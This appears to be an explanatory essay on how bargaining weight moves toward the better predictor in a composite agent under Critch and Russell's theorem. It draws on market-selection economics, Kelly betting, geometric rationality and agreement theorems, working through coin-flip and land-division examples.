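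The speed also depends on which belief is wrong. QuantEcon compares two beliefs about a random number between 0 and 1. Under the first, all values are equally likely, and under the second, high values are more likely. The log odds shift toward the first belief by 0.759 per observation when it is right, but toward the second by only 0.344 when that one is right. The second belief gives very low probability to numbers near zero, so it loses a lot of weight when they turn up.

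### What each side expects

In the original forecasts, Alice gives heads a 70% chance and Bob gives it 60%. Alice expects to reach equal weight after about 213 flips. Based on his forecast, Bob expects Alice's log odds to fall by 0.0226 per flip. As with the bet on the cake, each expects to gain at the other's expense.

Suppose Bob is right. On average, each flip multiplies Alice's odds by

$$0.6 \times \frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.4 \times \frac{0.3}{0.4} = 1,$$

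so the average of her odds over all possible runs stays at 1 to 99 for ever. Yet in any single run her odds tend to zero with probability 1. After 1,000 flips, they are typically about one in 600 billion.

Both statements are true because a few very lucky runs keep the average from falling. In these runs, about 70% of the flips land heads, though the chance of heads is only 60%, and Alice's odds become enormous. Such runs get rarer as the flips go on, but her odds in them grow just fast enough to compensate.

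The constant average also limits how often a party with the worse forecast can gain much weight by luck. If Bob is right, the chance that Alice's odds ever rise 99-fold, to even, is at most 1 in 99. Suppose the flips stop as soon as her odds reach even. Because her odds stay constant on average, stopping early can't raise their average above the starting 1/99. If more than one run in 99 reached even odds, those runs alone would push the average above that.

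By the same argument, if Alice is right, the chance that her odds ever fall to a hundredth of their starting value is at most 1 in 100. An accurate minority may have to wait a long time to gain weight, but it is unlikely to lose most of its weight through bad luck.

### When the parties learn

So far, Alice and Bob have ignored the evidence. A party that learns from it usually has several hypotheses and predicts by averaging their forecasts, weighting each forecast by how likely it currently thinks that hypothesis is.

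Suppose Alice and Bob know that the coin's chance of heads is either 70% or 60%. Alice gives the two hypotheses equal probability, while Bob gives the 70% hypothesis only a 5% chance. The true chance is 70%. Before the first flip, Alice's overall forecast is 65% and Bob's is 60.5%, so Alice tends to gain weight. But Bob learns from the flips, and after about 136 of them he typically finds the two hypotheses equally likely. Some time after that, he and Alice both give heads almost exactly a 70% chance, so they have nothing left to bet on.

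By then, Alice's odds have risen tenfold, from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, which is a weight of about 9%. The factor of ten is the ratio of the two parties' priors on the true hypothesis, 0.5 and 0.05. The probability a party gave to the whole sequence of flips is the sum, over all hypotheses, of its prior on each one times the probability of the sequence under it. After many flips, the term for the true hypothesis is far larger than the rest. Both parties give the sequence the same probability under that hypothesis, so dividing one total by the other leaves only the ratio of their priors. With a 60% coin, the factor would have been 0.5/0.95, and Alice's odds would have settled at about 1 to 188.

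This limits how much weight a minority can gain from a rival that learns. Alice's final odds can't exceed her starting odds divided by Bob's prior on the truth. For her to get from 1:99 to even odds, Bob must have started out giving the truth a probability of about 1% or less. If he found it only mildly surprising, even a million observations won't raise her weight by much.

QuantEcon simulated this kind of settling with two people who start with equal weights and give the true hypothesis priors of 0.3 and 0.7. After 40 observations, the first person's median share was 0.300, which matches the theory. When the two hypotheses are further apart, the shares settle sooner but at the same values. In another simulation, one person splits her belief equally between two hypotheses, while the other splits his equally among those two and a third, false one. She gives the truth a prior of one half and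 he gives it one third, so he loses weight for considering the extra hypothesis, but only until her share settles at 60%.

A party that has to estimate a number that could take any value in a range keeps losing weight to a party that knows the number from the start. Suppose Alice begins with every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely, while Bob says 70% from the start and is right. If exactly 7,000 of the first 10,000 flips land heads, Alice's odds against Bob fall by a factor of about 87. After a million flips with 700,000 heads, they have fallen by a factor of about 870. Her estimate keeps improving, but the total loss from her remaining errors grows without limit, so her weight tends to zero roughly as one over the square root of the number of flips.

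A party that doesn't learn loses weight much faster. If Alice had insisted on 60% for those 10,000 flips, her odds would have fallen by a factor with 94 digits. But the loss from learning grows quickly with the number of unknowns. For a party with $d$ unknown parameters, the loss in log odds after $T$ observations is about $\tfrac{d}{2}\log T$, a rate that Easley and colleagues take from earlier work on Bayesian learning. A party with ten more parameters to learn than its rival would lose a factor of about $10^{30}$ over a million observations. Blume and Easley found that in markets, too, among Bayesian learners whose hypotheses include the truth, those with fewer parameters to learn do better. If both parties have the same number of parameters to learn, these losses cancel and the odds can settle as before.

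### Parties that cannot learn the truth

If a party's list doesn't include the true hypothesis, the party becomes almost certain, as evidence comes in, of whichever hypothesis on the list has the lowest relative entropy. If neither party's list includes the truth, each ends up with its own best approximation, and the party with the closer one gains weight at a steady rate. In one of QuantEcon's simulations, half the numbers come from one person's model and half from the other's, so both models are wrong. The first person's relative entropy is 0.073 and the second's is 0.281. After 100 observations, the first person has, on average, 92% of the goods.

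A party loses all its weight if it gives zero probability to something that happens, as did the principal on the frozen lake who thought that the ice could not be slippery. A party can also give zero probability to a hypothesis while accepting that each individual observation is possible. For example, no single flip can contradict a person who is certain that a coin lands heads 60% of the time. But she can't learn from the flips, so if she is wrong, her weight declines exponentially.

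QuantEcon compares a person who is completely certain of one false hypothesis with another who is 99% certain of it and divides the remaining 1% between two alternatives. The second person needed about 500 observations to give the true alternative a probability of one half when it was similar to the false hypothesis, and about 18 when it was very different. The first person never changed his mind, and his share tended to zero in both cases.

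If he had given each alternative even a one-in-ten-billion chance, he would have learned the truth after about 2,200 observations in the first case or 79 in the second. He would then have survived, meaning that his share would have stayed above some positive level forever, in this case about two parts in a hundred million. A minority value could survive in this sense and still have almost no effect on what an agent does.

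The last possibility is a tie, in which two stubborn parties are equally far from the truth. Their log odds then have no trend and wander at random. QuantEcon simulated a tie 2,000 times, starting from equal shares. One party or the other had more than 95% of the goods in 43% of the runs after 10 observations, and in 96% after 2,000. The lead keeps switching between the parties, but each spends longer and longer with almost everything or almost nothing.

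Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, count both parties in a tie as survivors, because each one's share keeps recovering. But they also find that when each observation has more than three possible outcomes, a party whose beliefs lie between those of its rivals can tie with them on the long-run average and still vanish. (If its rivals are equally patient, the middle party must be less patient to tie, because its beliefs are more accurate and it would otherwise win.) Runs of luck in different directions favour different rivals, so the middle party does well only when luck is nearly balanced in every direction at once. With more than three outcomes, accumulated luck follows a random walk in three or more dimensions, which eventually leaves any such region and doesn't return.

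### The same law in financial markets

Economists reached the law by asking whether markets reward people who predict well. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the idea to arguments about companies. Critics had objected that real managers lack the information to maximize profits. Milton Friedman replied in 1953 that companies that happen to act as if they maximize profits will grow, while the others shrink. Armen Alchian had made a more modest claim in 1950, that success depends on beating one's actual competitors. As in a race, he wrote, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." In the 1960s, Paul Cootner argued that investors who forecast better get richer, and that their forecasts then have more influence on prices. Blume and Easley named the general idea the market selection hypothesis.

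Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give an example in which each investor's wealth can be tracked exactly. Each period has one of two outcomes, say heads or tails, and investors can buy contracts that pay one dollar on heads and contracts that pay one dollar on tails. All the investors have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, so each spends the same fraction of their wealth and divides the rest between the two contracts in proportion to the probabilities they assign to heads and tails.

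Suppose Alice has $1 to invest and Bob has $99, and they still forecast heads at 70% and 60%. Alice puts 70 cents on heads and Bob puts $59.40 on it. Together they invest $60.10 of their $100 in heads, so a contract that pays a dollar on heads costs 60.1 cents. This price is the average of their forecasts, weighted by wealth. If the coin lands heads, Alice gets about $1.16 and Bob gets about $98.84. The ratio of her wealth to his rises from 1/99 to about 1/85, a factor of 0.7/0.6. The price does not affect this ratio, because both paid the same price.

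So relative wealth in this market follows the same formula as the weight odds. Blume and Easley point out that the formula is also Bayes' rule, with each investor as a hypothesis and their share of the wealth as its probability. The market price is the forecast a single Bayesian would make with those hypotheses. Critch and Russell's hidden coin has the same structure. Because the market only averages its members' forecasts, selection can't make its price more accurate in the long run than the best forecast among them.

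The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, is to divide one's money in proportion to one's beliefs. It maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth, which is the expected change in its logarithm. If an investor whose probabilities are $q$ divides her money in other proportions $\alpha$, her expected growth rate falls by exactly $I_q(\alpha)$, whatever the prices are. Her best choice is therefore $\alpha = q$, which Easley and colleagues describe as betting one's beliefs.

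At a price of 60.1 cents, Alice would maximize her expected wealth by betting her whole dollar on heads, which returns about $1.16 on average, compared with $1.04 under the Kelly rule. But if she does this every time, the first tails will leave her with nothing. Blume and Easley describe earlier models in which investors with wrong beliefs earn higher expected returns than investors with correct ones by taking more risk, but higher expected returns do not show that these investors would survive.

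Selection does not depend on logarithmic utility. Sandroni proved in 2000, for one class of economies with equally patient investors, that if some investors have correct expectations, then only investors with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley extended this to every Pareto-optimal division of resources, as long as total resources stay within fixed bounds. Their explanation is that people with different fixed beliefs disagree completely about the long run. Suppose Alice is certain that the share of heads in an endless series of coin flips will approach 70%, while Bob is certain it will approach 60%. Alice will trade everything she would have had in a 60% world for a little more in a 70% world, and Bob will make the opposite trade. If the share does approach 70%, Bob will have traded away everything he would have had.

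### How much regret a party can afford

Easley and colleagues (2025, since revised) put Bayesian investors in a market with investors who use no-regret learning, a method from computer science that needs no prior and makes no assumption about what produces the outcomes. An investor's regret after $T$ periods is the log wealth she would have had with the best fixed division of her money, chosen in hindsight, minus her actual log wealth. Under a no-regret algorithm, regret grows more slowly than $T$, so average regret per period tends to zero.

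Everyone's regret uses the same hindsight benchmark, so the benchmark cancels when two investors are compared:

$$\log \frac{\text{Alice's wealth}}{\text{Bob's wealth}} = \text{Bob's regret} - \text{Alice's regret} + \log(\text{starting ratio}).$$

An investor therefore survives only if her regret stays within a constant of every rival's, which is a demanding condition. Suppose Alice's regret is $2\log T$ and Bob's is $\log T$. Both are learning very well by the usual standards of computer science, but after a million periods Alice's wealth has fallen by a factor of a million relative to Bob's.

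If a Bayesian's finite list of hypotheses includes the truth, its expected regret never exceeds a fixed constant. Even an investor who knew the true probabilities would have some regret, because some other division of wealth always turns out slightly better by luck. The best no-regret algorithms guarantee that regret grows no faster than $\log T$. If their regret keeps growing, their share of wealth shrinks to zero when they compete with this Bayesian.

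The result reverses if the Bayesian's list does not include the truth. Her regret then grows in proportion to $T$, and her share of the wealth vanishes against any no-regret learner, however small her error. A smaller error only delays this. Halving it roughly quadruples the period in which she can expect to hold more than half the wealth against a rival with constant regret, and multiplies that period by about sixteen against a slower learner, whose regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$.

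Easley and colleagues also consider a Bayesian whose list of hypotheses includes the right one but whose updating is slightly unsteady. At each step, she gives a little too much weight to either the new observation or her previous beliefs, with equal probability. The errors average out, but her beliefs never settle, and she too vanishes against any rival that converges on the truth. If the parts of a mind are only roughly Bayesian, a part that has the right hypothesis may still lose its weight to one that learns more steadily.

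A list that includes the right hypothesis can also fail when the world changes. For example, a learner who starts with the 70% and 60% hypotheses equally likely and sees 10,000 flips of a 70% coin will have log odds of about 216 against the 60% hypothesis. If someone then swaps the coin for a 60% one, each flip reduces those log odds by only 0.0226 on average, so she needs about 9,600 more flips before she finds the two hypotheses equally likely again. Likewise, a party that predicted badly for a long time and then starts to predict well will need about as long to recover its bargaining weight.

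Easley and colleagues propose a small change to Bayes' rule that speeds up the learner's recovery. After each update at time $t$, the learner adds $1/t^2$ to the probability of every hypothesis and rescales the total to 1. After 10,000 flips, the 60% hypothesis still has a probability of at least about one in a hundred million, so the learner can typically recover in about 800 flips or fewer. If the world never changes, her regret still stays below a constant with high probability. If it changes a few times among hypotheses on her list, her regret grows only as $\log T$. For a learner whose list may be wrong, they suggest running a no-regret algorithm alongside the Bayesian one and switching to it permanently if the Bayesian one falls too far behind.

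These methods help a party keep its weight by predicting better. An agent could also apply the same floor directly to its parties' weights, so that a losing minority's weight never fell below $1/t^2$. After a million observations the floor would be one in a trillion, which would protect the minority very little. If the floor changed what the agent did, the agent's policy would in general no longer be ex ante Pareto-optimal, because the weights would no longer follow the likelihoods.

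### When better predictors do not take over

The results about markets assume a complete market, in which investors can bet on everything they disagree about. Blume and Easley show that in an incomplete market, people with wrong beliefs can drive out people with right ones. For example, investors who are too optimistic about an asset bid up its price. Those who see that it is overpriced may reasonably save less and spend more now. The optimists keep saving and eventually own nearly everything. In a complete market, the better-informed investors could have bet directly against the optimists' mistake. Similarly, if the parties in a composite agent could bet on only some of their disagreements, the theorem would not guarantee that weight moves to the better predictor.

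Blume and Easley note that selection may also fail if total resources grow too quickly or new people keep arriving. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, Bouchaud and Farmer (2020) modeled a market in which people bet on a public signal, such as whether an influential journalist will write an optimistic article. People's beliefs influence the outcome, because the chance of an optimistic article equals the average of everyone's beliefs about that chance.

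In the first version of Bouchaud and Farmer's model, everyone lives for ever. In simulations with half a million people, nearly all disagreement disappears within about 75 rounds, although opinion settles on a different value in each simulation. In the next version, people die and are replaced by newcomers who have random opinions and learn without using the earlier history, so disagreement never ends. Some people become very rich because their bold bets happen to pay off, and market prices then reflect the opinions of the rich more than the average opinion, which is the true probability. The market therefore does not favour people with accurate beliefs, even though it is complete.

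Bouchaud and Farmer say that the replacement of people is central to this result. In Critch and Russell's theorem, the set of parties is fixed from the start. If a mind kept forming new parts, and each began with some weight, no part would last long enough for the long-run results to apply. A part's weight at any moment could then depend as much on when it formed and whether its first few predictions were lucky as on how well it predicts.

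## From a weight to a share of what the agent does

When Alice and Bob agreed about the cake, Alice got nothing with a weight of 1% and half the cake with a weight of 40%, because the robot maximizes a weighted sum and doesn't divide the cake in proportion to the weights. What a party loses as its weight falls therefore depends on how much it values each extra slice and how much the other party wants that slice.

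### Dividing a resource

Suppose the robot controls something it can divide as finely as it likes, such as land. Economists often assume that people value such a resource with constant relative risk aversion. One number, $g$, describes how fast the value of extra land falls as a party's holding grows. Each time the holding doubles, the value of one more acre falls by a factor of $2^g$. If $g$ is 0, an acre is always worth the same, and utility is linear. If $g$ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and each doubling halves the value of another acre. If $g$ is 2, each doubling cuts it to a quarter. A higher $g$ also makes a party more cautious about gambles, because a large holding is not much better than a moderate one.

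If the robot gives Alice a fraction $s$ of the land, a little more is worth $s^{-g}$ to her and $(1-s)^{-g}$ to Bob, in suitable units. In the best division the weighted values are equal, because otherwise the robot could raise the total by moving an acre from one to the other. Therefore

$$w_1 s^{-g} = w_2 (1-s)^{-g}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{s}{1-s} = \left(\frac{w_1}{w_2}\right)^{1/g}.$$

If Alice's weight is a millionth of the other party's, she gets a millionth of the land when $g$ is 1, about a thousandth when $g$ is 2, and about a hundredth when $g$ is 3. When $g$ is one half, she gets a trillionth. With linear utility, each extra acre is worth as much to a party as the last, so the party with the larger weight gets all the land.

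If Alice and Bob have different values of $g$, hers matters most while her share is small. If her $g$ is 2 and Bob's utility is linear, she gets a thousandth of the land even when her weight is a millionth of his, because her first few acres are worth so much to her. But if her utility is linear and Bob's $g$ is 2, she gets nothing until her weight exceeds his.

The exponent also sets how fast predictions change a party's share. The log odds of the share move $1/g$ times as fast as the log odds of the weight, so when a party predicts badly, the log odds of its share fall half as fast with $g$ at 2 as with $g$ at 1.

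### A party that is easily satisfied

Now suppose that 0.1% of the land would give Alice everything she wants. Her utility rises steadily from 0 with no land to 1 with 0.1% of it, and then stays at 1. Bob's rises steadily from 0 with no land to 1 with all of it. Giving Alice her 0.1% raises her utility by 1 and lowers Bob's by 0.001, so the robot does it whenever her weight is more than a thousandth of his. If her weight is less than that, she gets nothing, because any land she received would lower Bob's weighted utility by more than it raised hers.

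Suppose she starts at odds of 1 to 99 and predicts coin flips worse than Bob, so that her log odds fall by an average of 0.0216 per flip, as they did when she gave heads a 60% chance and the true chance was 70%. Her log odds have to fall by $\log(1000/99)$, or about 2.31, to reach the edge, which takes about 107 flips. The table compares her with a party that has constant relative risk aversion and the same record, ignoring luck.

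| Flips | Alice's weight odds | Her share if she wants only 0.1% | Her share if $g = 1$ for both | Her share if $g = 2$ for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1 to 860 | 0.1% | 0.12% | 3.3% |
| 200 | 1 to 7,400 | 0 | 0.013% | 1.1% |
| 427 | 1 to a million | 0 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Satiation delays Alice's loss and then makes it sudden. For about a hundred flips, she could see no sign in her land that her position was getting worse. The timing of the loss is also hard to predict, because luck can easily shift it by dozens of flips and her odds may cross 1 to 1,000 more than once. If they are just below that threshold, a single tails multiplies them by 0.4/0.3 and restores her whole 0.1%.

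The robot stops giving Alice what she wants when the ratio of her weight to Bob's falls to his loss divided by her gain. If her wants took only a millionth of the land from him, she would keep everything until that ratio reached one to a million, after about 427 flips. Making his loss a thousand times smaller only quadruples the delay. If she wanted several things that took different amounts from Bob, the robot would drop them one at a time, starting with the one that took the most from him relative to the good it did her.

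The outcome depends greatly on which party has limited wants. If Bob has no use for more than 99% of the land, the robot gives Alice the remaining 1% as long as her weight is above zero.

### Shares in proportion to weight

A rule that gave each party a share equal to its weight would avoid these all-or-nothing outcomes. In the online series *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) defends a family of methods that work roughly this way, including Kelly betting and Nash's bargaining solution. These methods maximize a geometric average, which multiplies values where an ordinary average adds them. This is equivalent to maximizing the expected logarithm.

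Suppose someone has $100 and thinks a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads. She can bet on either side at even odds. If she maximizes her expected money, she bets all $100 on heads, and the 30% chance she gives tails has no effect on her bet. Garrabrant suggests treating her possible future selves as stakeholders, each with a claim on the money in proportion to its probability. The self who will see heads bets $70 on heads, and the self who will see tails bets $30 on tails. The net bet is $40 on heads, which is the Kelly bet.

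An advantage of proportional betting is that people place the same total bet whether they bet separately or pool their money and average their forecasts, weighted by how much money each has. Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 each, and Alice gives heads 70% while Bob gives it 20%. Alice puts $70 on heads and $30 on tails, a net $40 on heads. Bob puts a net $60 on tails, so together they have a net $20 on tails. If they pool their money, they have $200 and a forecast of 45%, and they still put a net $20 on tails. If each instead bets everything on the likelier side, their separate bets cancel, but the pool puts all $200 on tails. Under that rule, a pool that thinks one side is only slightly likelier bets all its money on that side, so people have a reason to fight over who belongs to which pool.

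For goals, the geometric rule maximizes $U_1^{\,p}\,U_2^{\,1-p}$, where $p$ is Alice's weight. If both utilities are linear in land and $p$ is 1%, she gets 1% of the land. Multiplying all of her utilities by ten makes no difference, because every option's score rises by the same factor. So unlike a bargaining weight, $p$ doesn't depend on the units of utility.

But the rule needs a zero point for each party. In the calculation above, zero meant having no land. If Alice could get 5% of the land without an agreement, and her zero is set there, she gets 5% plus 1% of the remaining 95%, or nearly 6%.

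Another objection is that the rule assumes a particular scale of utility. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, an online essay, makes this objection with the example of someone who cares only about her average winnings and can repeatedly make a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of success. She stakes everything each time. After ten bets she has about one chance in 840 of having any money left, but in that case she has 1,024 times what she started with. A Kelly bettor would stake only 2% of her money each time. Most people would find that far more sensible, but it would lower the expected utility of someone whose utility is linear in money. Likewise, the robot would split land in proportion to weight even without the rule if the parties had logarithmic utility, but for parties with other utilities the rule replaces part of what they want with something else.

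An agent that follows the rule also doesn't rank gambles by expected utility, as Garrabrant acknowledges in the title of one post, *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*. (VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, who gave the standard conditions for expected-utility preferences.) Suppose the robot has one indivisible prize, and Alice and Bob have equal weights. Giving the prize to either of them scores zero, because the other's utility is zero. Tossing a fair coin for it gives each an expected utility of one half and scores above zero. So the robot strictly prefers the coin toss to both of its possible results, which no expected-utility maximizer does. If it reapplied the rule after the toss, it would want to toss the coin again.

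Dividing each resource separately can also miss trades. In an example from *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob bargain over tokens that they value differently. Suppose there are 100 tokens, worth $1 each to Alice and $10 each to Bob. Nash's solution gives them 50 each, but if Bob takes all the tokens and pays Alice $200, both are better off. According to the essay, the mistake was leaving payments out of the list of options. A composite agent could make the same mistake by considering its decisions one at a time.

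Geometric aggregation doesn't stop bet-settling either. Suppose both utilities are linear, Alice's weight is 1%, and she gives heads a 70% chance while Bob gives it 60%. If the robot takes the geometric average of what each party expects from the whole policy, Alice gets about 1.7% of the land on heads and none on tails. If it instead takes the logarithm of each party's utility separately in each outcome, as the argument about future selves suggests, she gets about 1.16% on heads and 0.75% on tails. She then always keeps some land, but if the parties' utilities really are linear, both would prefer a bet close to the first one. Under the second rule, the ratio of her share to Bob's still rises and falls with the likelihoods, so her share tends to zero if she keeps predicting worse than he does.

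### Patience

A share can change over time for reasons that have nothing to do with prediction. Suppose the robot harvests a fresh crop each period and divides it between Alice and Bob, who have logarithmic utility. Each of them values later harvests less. A discount factor of 0.99 means that a party counts the utility of the next harvest at 99% of the utility of this one. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the two discount factors, then at time $t$ the best division is

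$$\frac{\text{Alice's share}}{\text{Bob's share}} = \frac{w_1}{w_2}\times\left(\frac{\delta_1}{\delta_2}\right)^{t}\times\frac{\text{Alice's likelihood}}{\text{Bob's likelihood}}.$$

Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, but her discount factor is 0.99 and his is 0.98. If Alice has 1% of the bargaining weight, she gets 1% of the first harvest, half of the harvest about 453 periods later, and eventually almost all of it. Her weight stays at 1% throughout, because it multiplies her utility for the whole history. Her share of the harvest grows because Bob preferred to take more of what he was due early on.

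In the long run, the party with the higher survival index ends up with everything. The index comes from Blume and Easley's analysis and combines patience and accuracy. QuantEcon derives it as the logarithm of a party's discount factor minus its relative entropy. Alice's greater patience adds $\log(0.99/0.98)$, or about 0.010 per period, but her worse forecasts subtract 0.0216, so her log share odds still fall by 0.0114 per period. Her odds take about 202 periods to drop from 1:99 to 1:1,000, compared with 107 if she and Bob were equally patient. Her patience would outweigh her worse forecasts only if Bob's discount factor were below about 0.969.

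Impatience can outweigh even a large advantage in forecasting. QuantEcon simulated a person whose forecasts beat her rival's by 0.208 per observation. The rival's discount factor was 0.99. Her share tended to one when her discount factor was 0.95 or 0.85, but to zero when it was 0.75.

These comparisons assume one observation per period. Discounting depends on how much time passes, while bet-settling depends on how much the agent observes. If the robot saw a hundred coin flips between harvests, the gap in forecasting would grow to 2.16 per period, and ordinary differences in patience would hardly matter.

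### Growth, habits and caution

As the total grows, parties with fixed weights and the same beliefs can get very different shares. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal weights, but her $g$ is 2 and his is 1. The robot then gives Alice the square root of the number of acres it gives Bob. Out of 110 acres, she gets 10 and he gets 100. Out of 10,100, she gets 100. Out of about a million, she gets about 1,000, or a tenth of 1%. Alice's holding grows, but extra land loses value faster for her than for Bob, so he gets most of the increase.

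Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, studied this effect in markets where people also differ in their habits. A person with a strong habit judges her consumption against a standard of living that rises with everyone's past consumption. If her risk aversion without the habit is $g$ and the strength of the habit is $b$, she behaves in the long run as if her risk aversion were $g + (1-g)b$. For example, if $g$ is 3 and $b$ is one half, this effective risk aversion is 2. If everyone is equally patient and accurate and the economy is growing, the person with the lowest effective risk aversion ends up with everything.

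When $g$ is above 1, strong habits help a person survive because, according to Muraviev, people who must keep up with a rising standard bet more heavily on good times. This advantage can outweigh a false belief. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a year with a volatility of 3%, and two investors both have $g$ at 3. One has no habit and knows the average growth rate. The other has a habit of one half and is wrong about growth by half a percentage point. By Muraviev's formula, the habit adds 0.020 a year and the mistake subtracts about 0.014, so the investor with the habit drives out the other despite being wrong. When $g$ is below 1, weak habits are the advantage.

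Even when people differ only in their beliefs, the person whose estimate is numerically closest to the truth may not outlast the others. In one of Muraviev's cases, a public signal has a correlation of 0.5 with changes in the growth rate. Someone who thinks the correlation is zero outlasts someone who thinks it is 0.9, although 0.9 is closer to 0.5. This happens because survival depends on the forecasts a belief produces, and trusting a weak signal too much can produce worse forecasts than ignoring it.

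Caution can also favour inaccurate beliefs. In the market model of *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (2023), wealth ends up with people whose beliefs are too optimistic if investors are more risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies, and with people whose beliefs are too pessimistic if investors are risk-neutral. Kelly's bets make wealth grow fastest, and a very cautious investor bets that much only if she overestimates her chances. Beliefs are most accurate in the long run when utility is logarithmic.

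Economists also separate a party's share from its influence on prices. *Survival with Ambiguity* (Guerdijkova and Sciubba, 2012) studies consumers who dislike not knowing the probabilities they face. If that uncertainty fades over time, or if total resources carry no risk, these consumers survive but don't affect prices in the long run. In *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (2026), by contrast, an investor who never learns loses her share of consumption because she is too optimistic at some times and too pessimistic at others. These errors can offset one another in the value of bonds that mature in the distant future, so her beliefs may still affect the prices of those bonds after her share has gone to zero.

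### Saving a way out of extinction

So far, one number, $g$, has described both how much a party dislikes risk and how reluctant it is to move consumption from one period to another. Recursive preferences, which many financial economists use, separate the two. The intertemporal elasticity of substitution measures a party's willingness to move consumption over time, and with the usual kind of utility it has to equal $1/g$.

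Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, found that with recursive preferences, people with less accurate beliefs can survive alongside people with accurate ones or even take over. This can happen when everyone has the same preferences. An earlier version, Borovička (2013), explains how someone with almost no wealth can "outsave" extinction. Her richer rival sets the prices, and because she disagrees with him, some assets look like bargains to her. If her elasticity is above 1, the high returns she expects make her save more, which can help her survive even if she is wrong about the returns.

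Suppose total output has a volatility of 2% a year, Alice overestimates its growth by half a percentage point, and Bob is exactly right. Both have a risk aversion of 2. With ordinary preferences, her log weight odds fall by about 0.031 a year, and her share shrinks toward zero. Now let both have an elasticity of 2, and suppose her share is already close to zero. By the formulas in QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, her investments grow about 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly than Bob's, but she spends about 2.1 percentage points less of her wealth each year than he does, so her wealth grows about 1.5 points faster than his. If Bob nearly runs out of wealth, he recovers in the same way, so both survive.

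QuantEcon shows that two people with different beliefs can both survive only if their risk aversion is greater than one divided by their elasticity, that is, if they prefer to learn the outcome of a gamble early. If their risk aversion is lower than that, luck may determine who ends up with everything, regardless of whose beliefs are better. Borovička finds that if risk aversion is high enough, the more optimistic person always wins, even if she is less accurate, because she holds more of the risky assets, which pay high returns.

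These results don't contradict Critch and Russell's theorem, which assumes that each party ranks policies by expected utility. People with recursive preferences also care about when they learn an outcome, so the theorem's rule for updating weights doesn't apply to them. Avoiding extinction also depends on being able to save. A subagent could avoid extinction this way only if the composite agent let it trade some of its claim on today's decisions for a larger claim on later ones.

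## Whether subagents would, and should, stand by such bets

The argument that an agent must shift weight toward the better predictor has three premises: the parties still disagree after learning each other's beliefs, they judge a policy by what each expects from it at the start, and neither can change the policy once they have chosen it. Economists have attacked the first two premises, and the third fails whenever the loser of a bet can reopen the deal.

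### Would informed parties still disagree?

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved the agreement theorem. Suppose two people start with the same prior and update it by Bayes' rule. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob both start by thinking a red cake and a green cake are equally likely. Each then gets a tip from a different friend, and both know that each friend is right nine times in ten. Alice's friend says red and Bob's says green, so she gives red 90% and he gives it 10%, as in the cake bet. But once they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other's friend said. The tips cancel out, both return to 50%, and neither wants the bet any more.

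Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong list three sources of disagreement in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (2014): different information, different priors and errors in updating. Aumann's theorem deals with the first, and Robin Hanson's *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* with the second. Suppose Alice learns that she expects red cakes only because of some accident of upbringing, and that a similar accident made Bob expect green ones. If neither accident had anything to do with cakes, she has no reason to trust her prior over his. To keep it, she must believe that it came from a process more closely connected to the truth than the one that produced Bob's. So people who agree about where their priors came from should have the same priors. Two subagents that formed in the same mind might find it hard to keep disagreeing about where their priors came from, unless they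 formed in very different circumstances.

When Filan put these arguments to him, Critch replied that Aumann's assumptions are far from true of people. He said that if the theorem requires a 1 on some scale of agreement, real people might reach 0.3. People differ in genes, culture and education, and whatever counts as a person's prior probably formed before they had met many others.

Critch also doubts that people ever have common knowledge of a disagreement. Two people might argue about privacy from AI systems until they reach a testable question, such as whether people without that privacy will become distressed, but they may still mean different things by "distressed". In his experience, if people who seem to disagree keep talking, they can always find some confusion or some difference in information.

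This second reply also counts against applying Critch's own theorem to people, because the theorem needs the same common knowledge. In a footnote, he says a weaker condition is enough, namely a persistent disagreement that the machine can't mediate.

He also told Filan that people change their beliefs just by thinking, and called the framework's failure to allow for this a major shortcoming. Under the theorem, a party gains or loses weight according to the forecasts that follow from its original prior. The theorem doesn't cover what should happen when a subagent finds a mistake in its own reasoning halfway through.

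### Trading weight for information

A party with private information may not want to give it away. Suppose the robot spends 40 of every 100 days digging wells for Alice and 60 building fences for Bob. Only Bob knows which of two fields has water. If the robot divides Alice's digging evenly between the fields, half her wells are dry, so only 20 of her days produce water. She would gain by giving up fewer than 20 days for what Bob knows. But she can't judge what his information is worth until she hears it, and after that she has no reason to give up any days for it.

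Critch tentatively suggests arranging such trades by having each party state its belief as a function of the other's, then using a mathematical procedure to find a stable pair of beliefs, meaning one that satisfies both functions. Suppose Alice starts at 90% for red and Bob at 10%, and each agrees to move to the midpoint between their own starting figure and the other's final one. The only stable pair is about 63% for Alice and 37% for Bob. But if each says "I will believe whatever you believe", every pair of equal beliefs is stable, and the procedure can't choose among them. Critch notes that cases with several stable pairs raise many questions.

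### Spurious unanimity

The second premise is that the parties should judge a policy by what each expects from it. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, question this with the example of a duel. Two gentlemen agree to fight, though either can back down. For each man, winning has a utility of 1, not fighting 0, and losing, which is fatal, −5. A man who thinks he has a 90% chance of winning expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so he prefers to fight.

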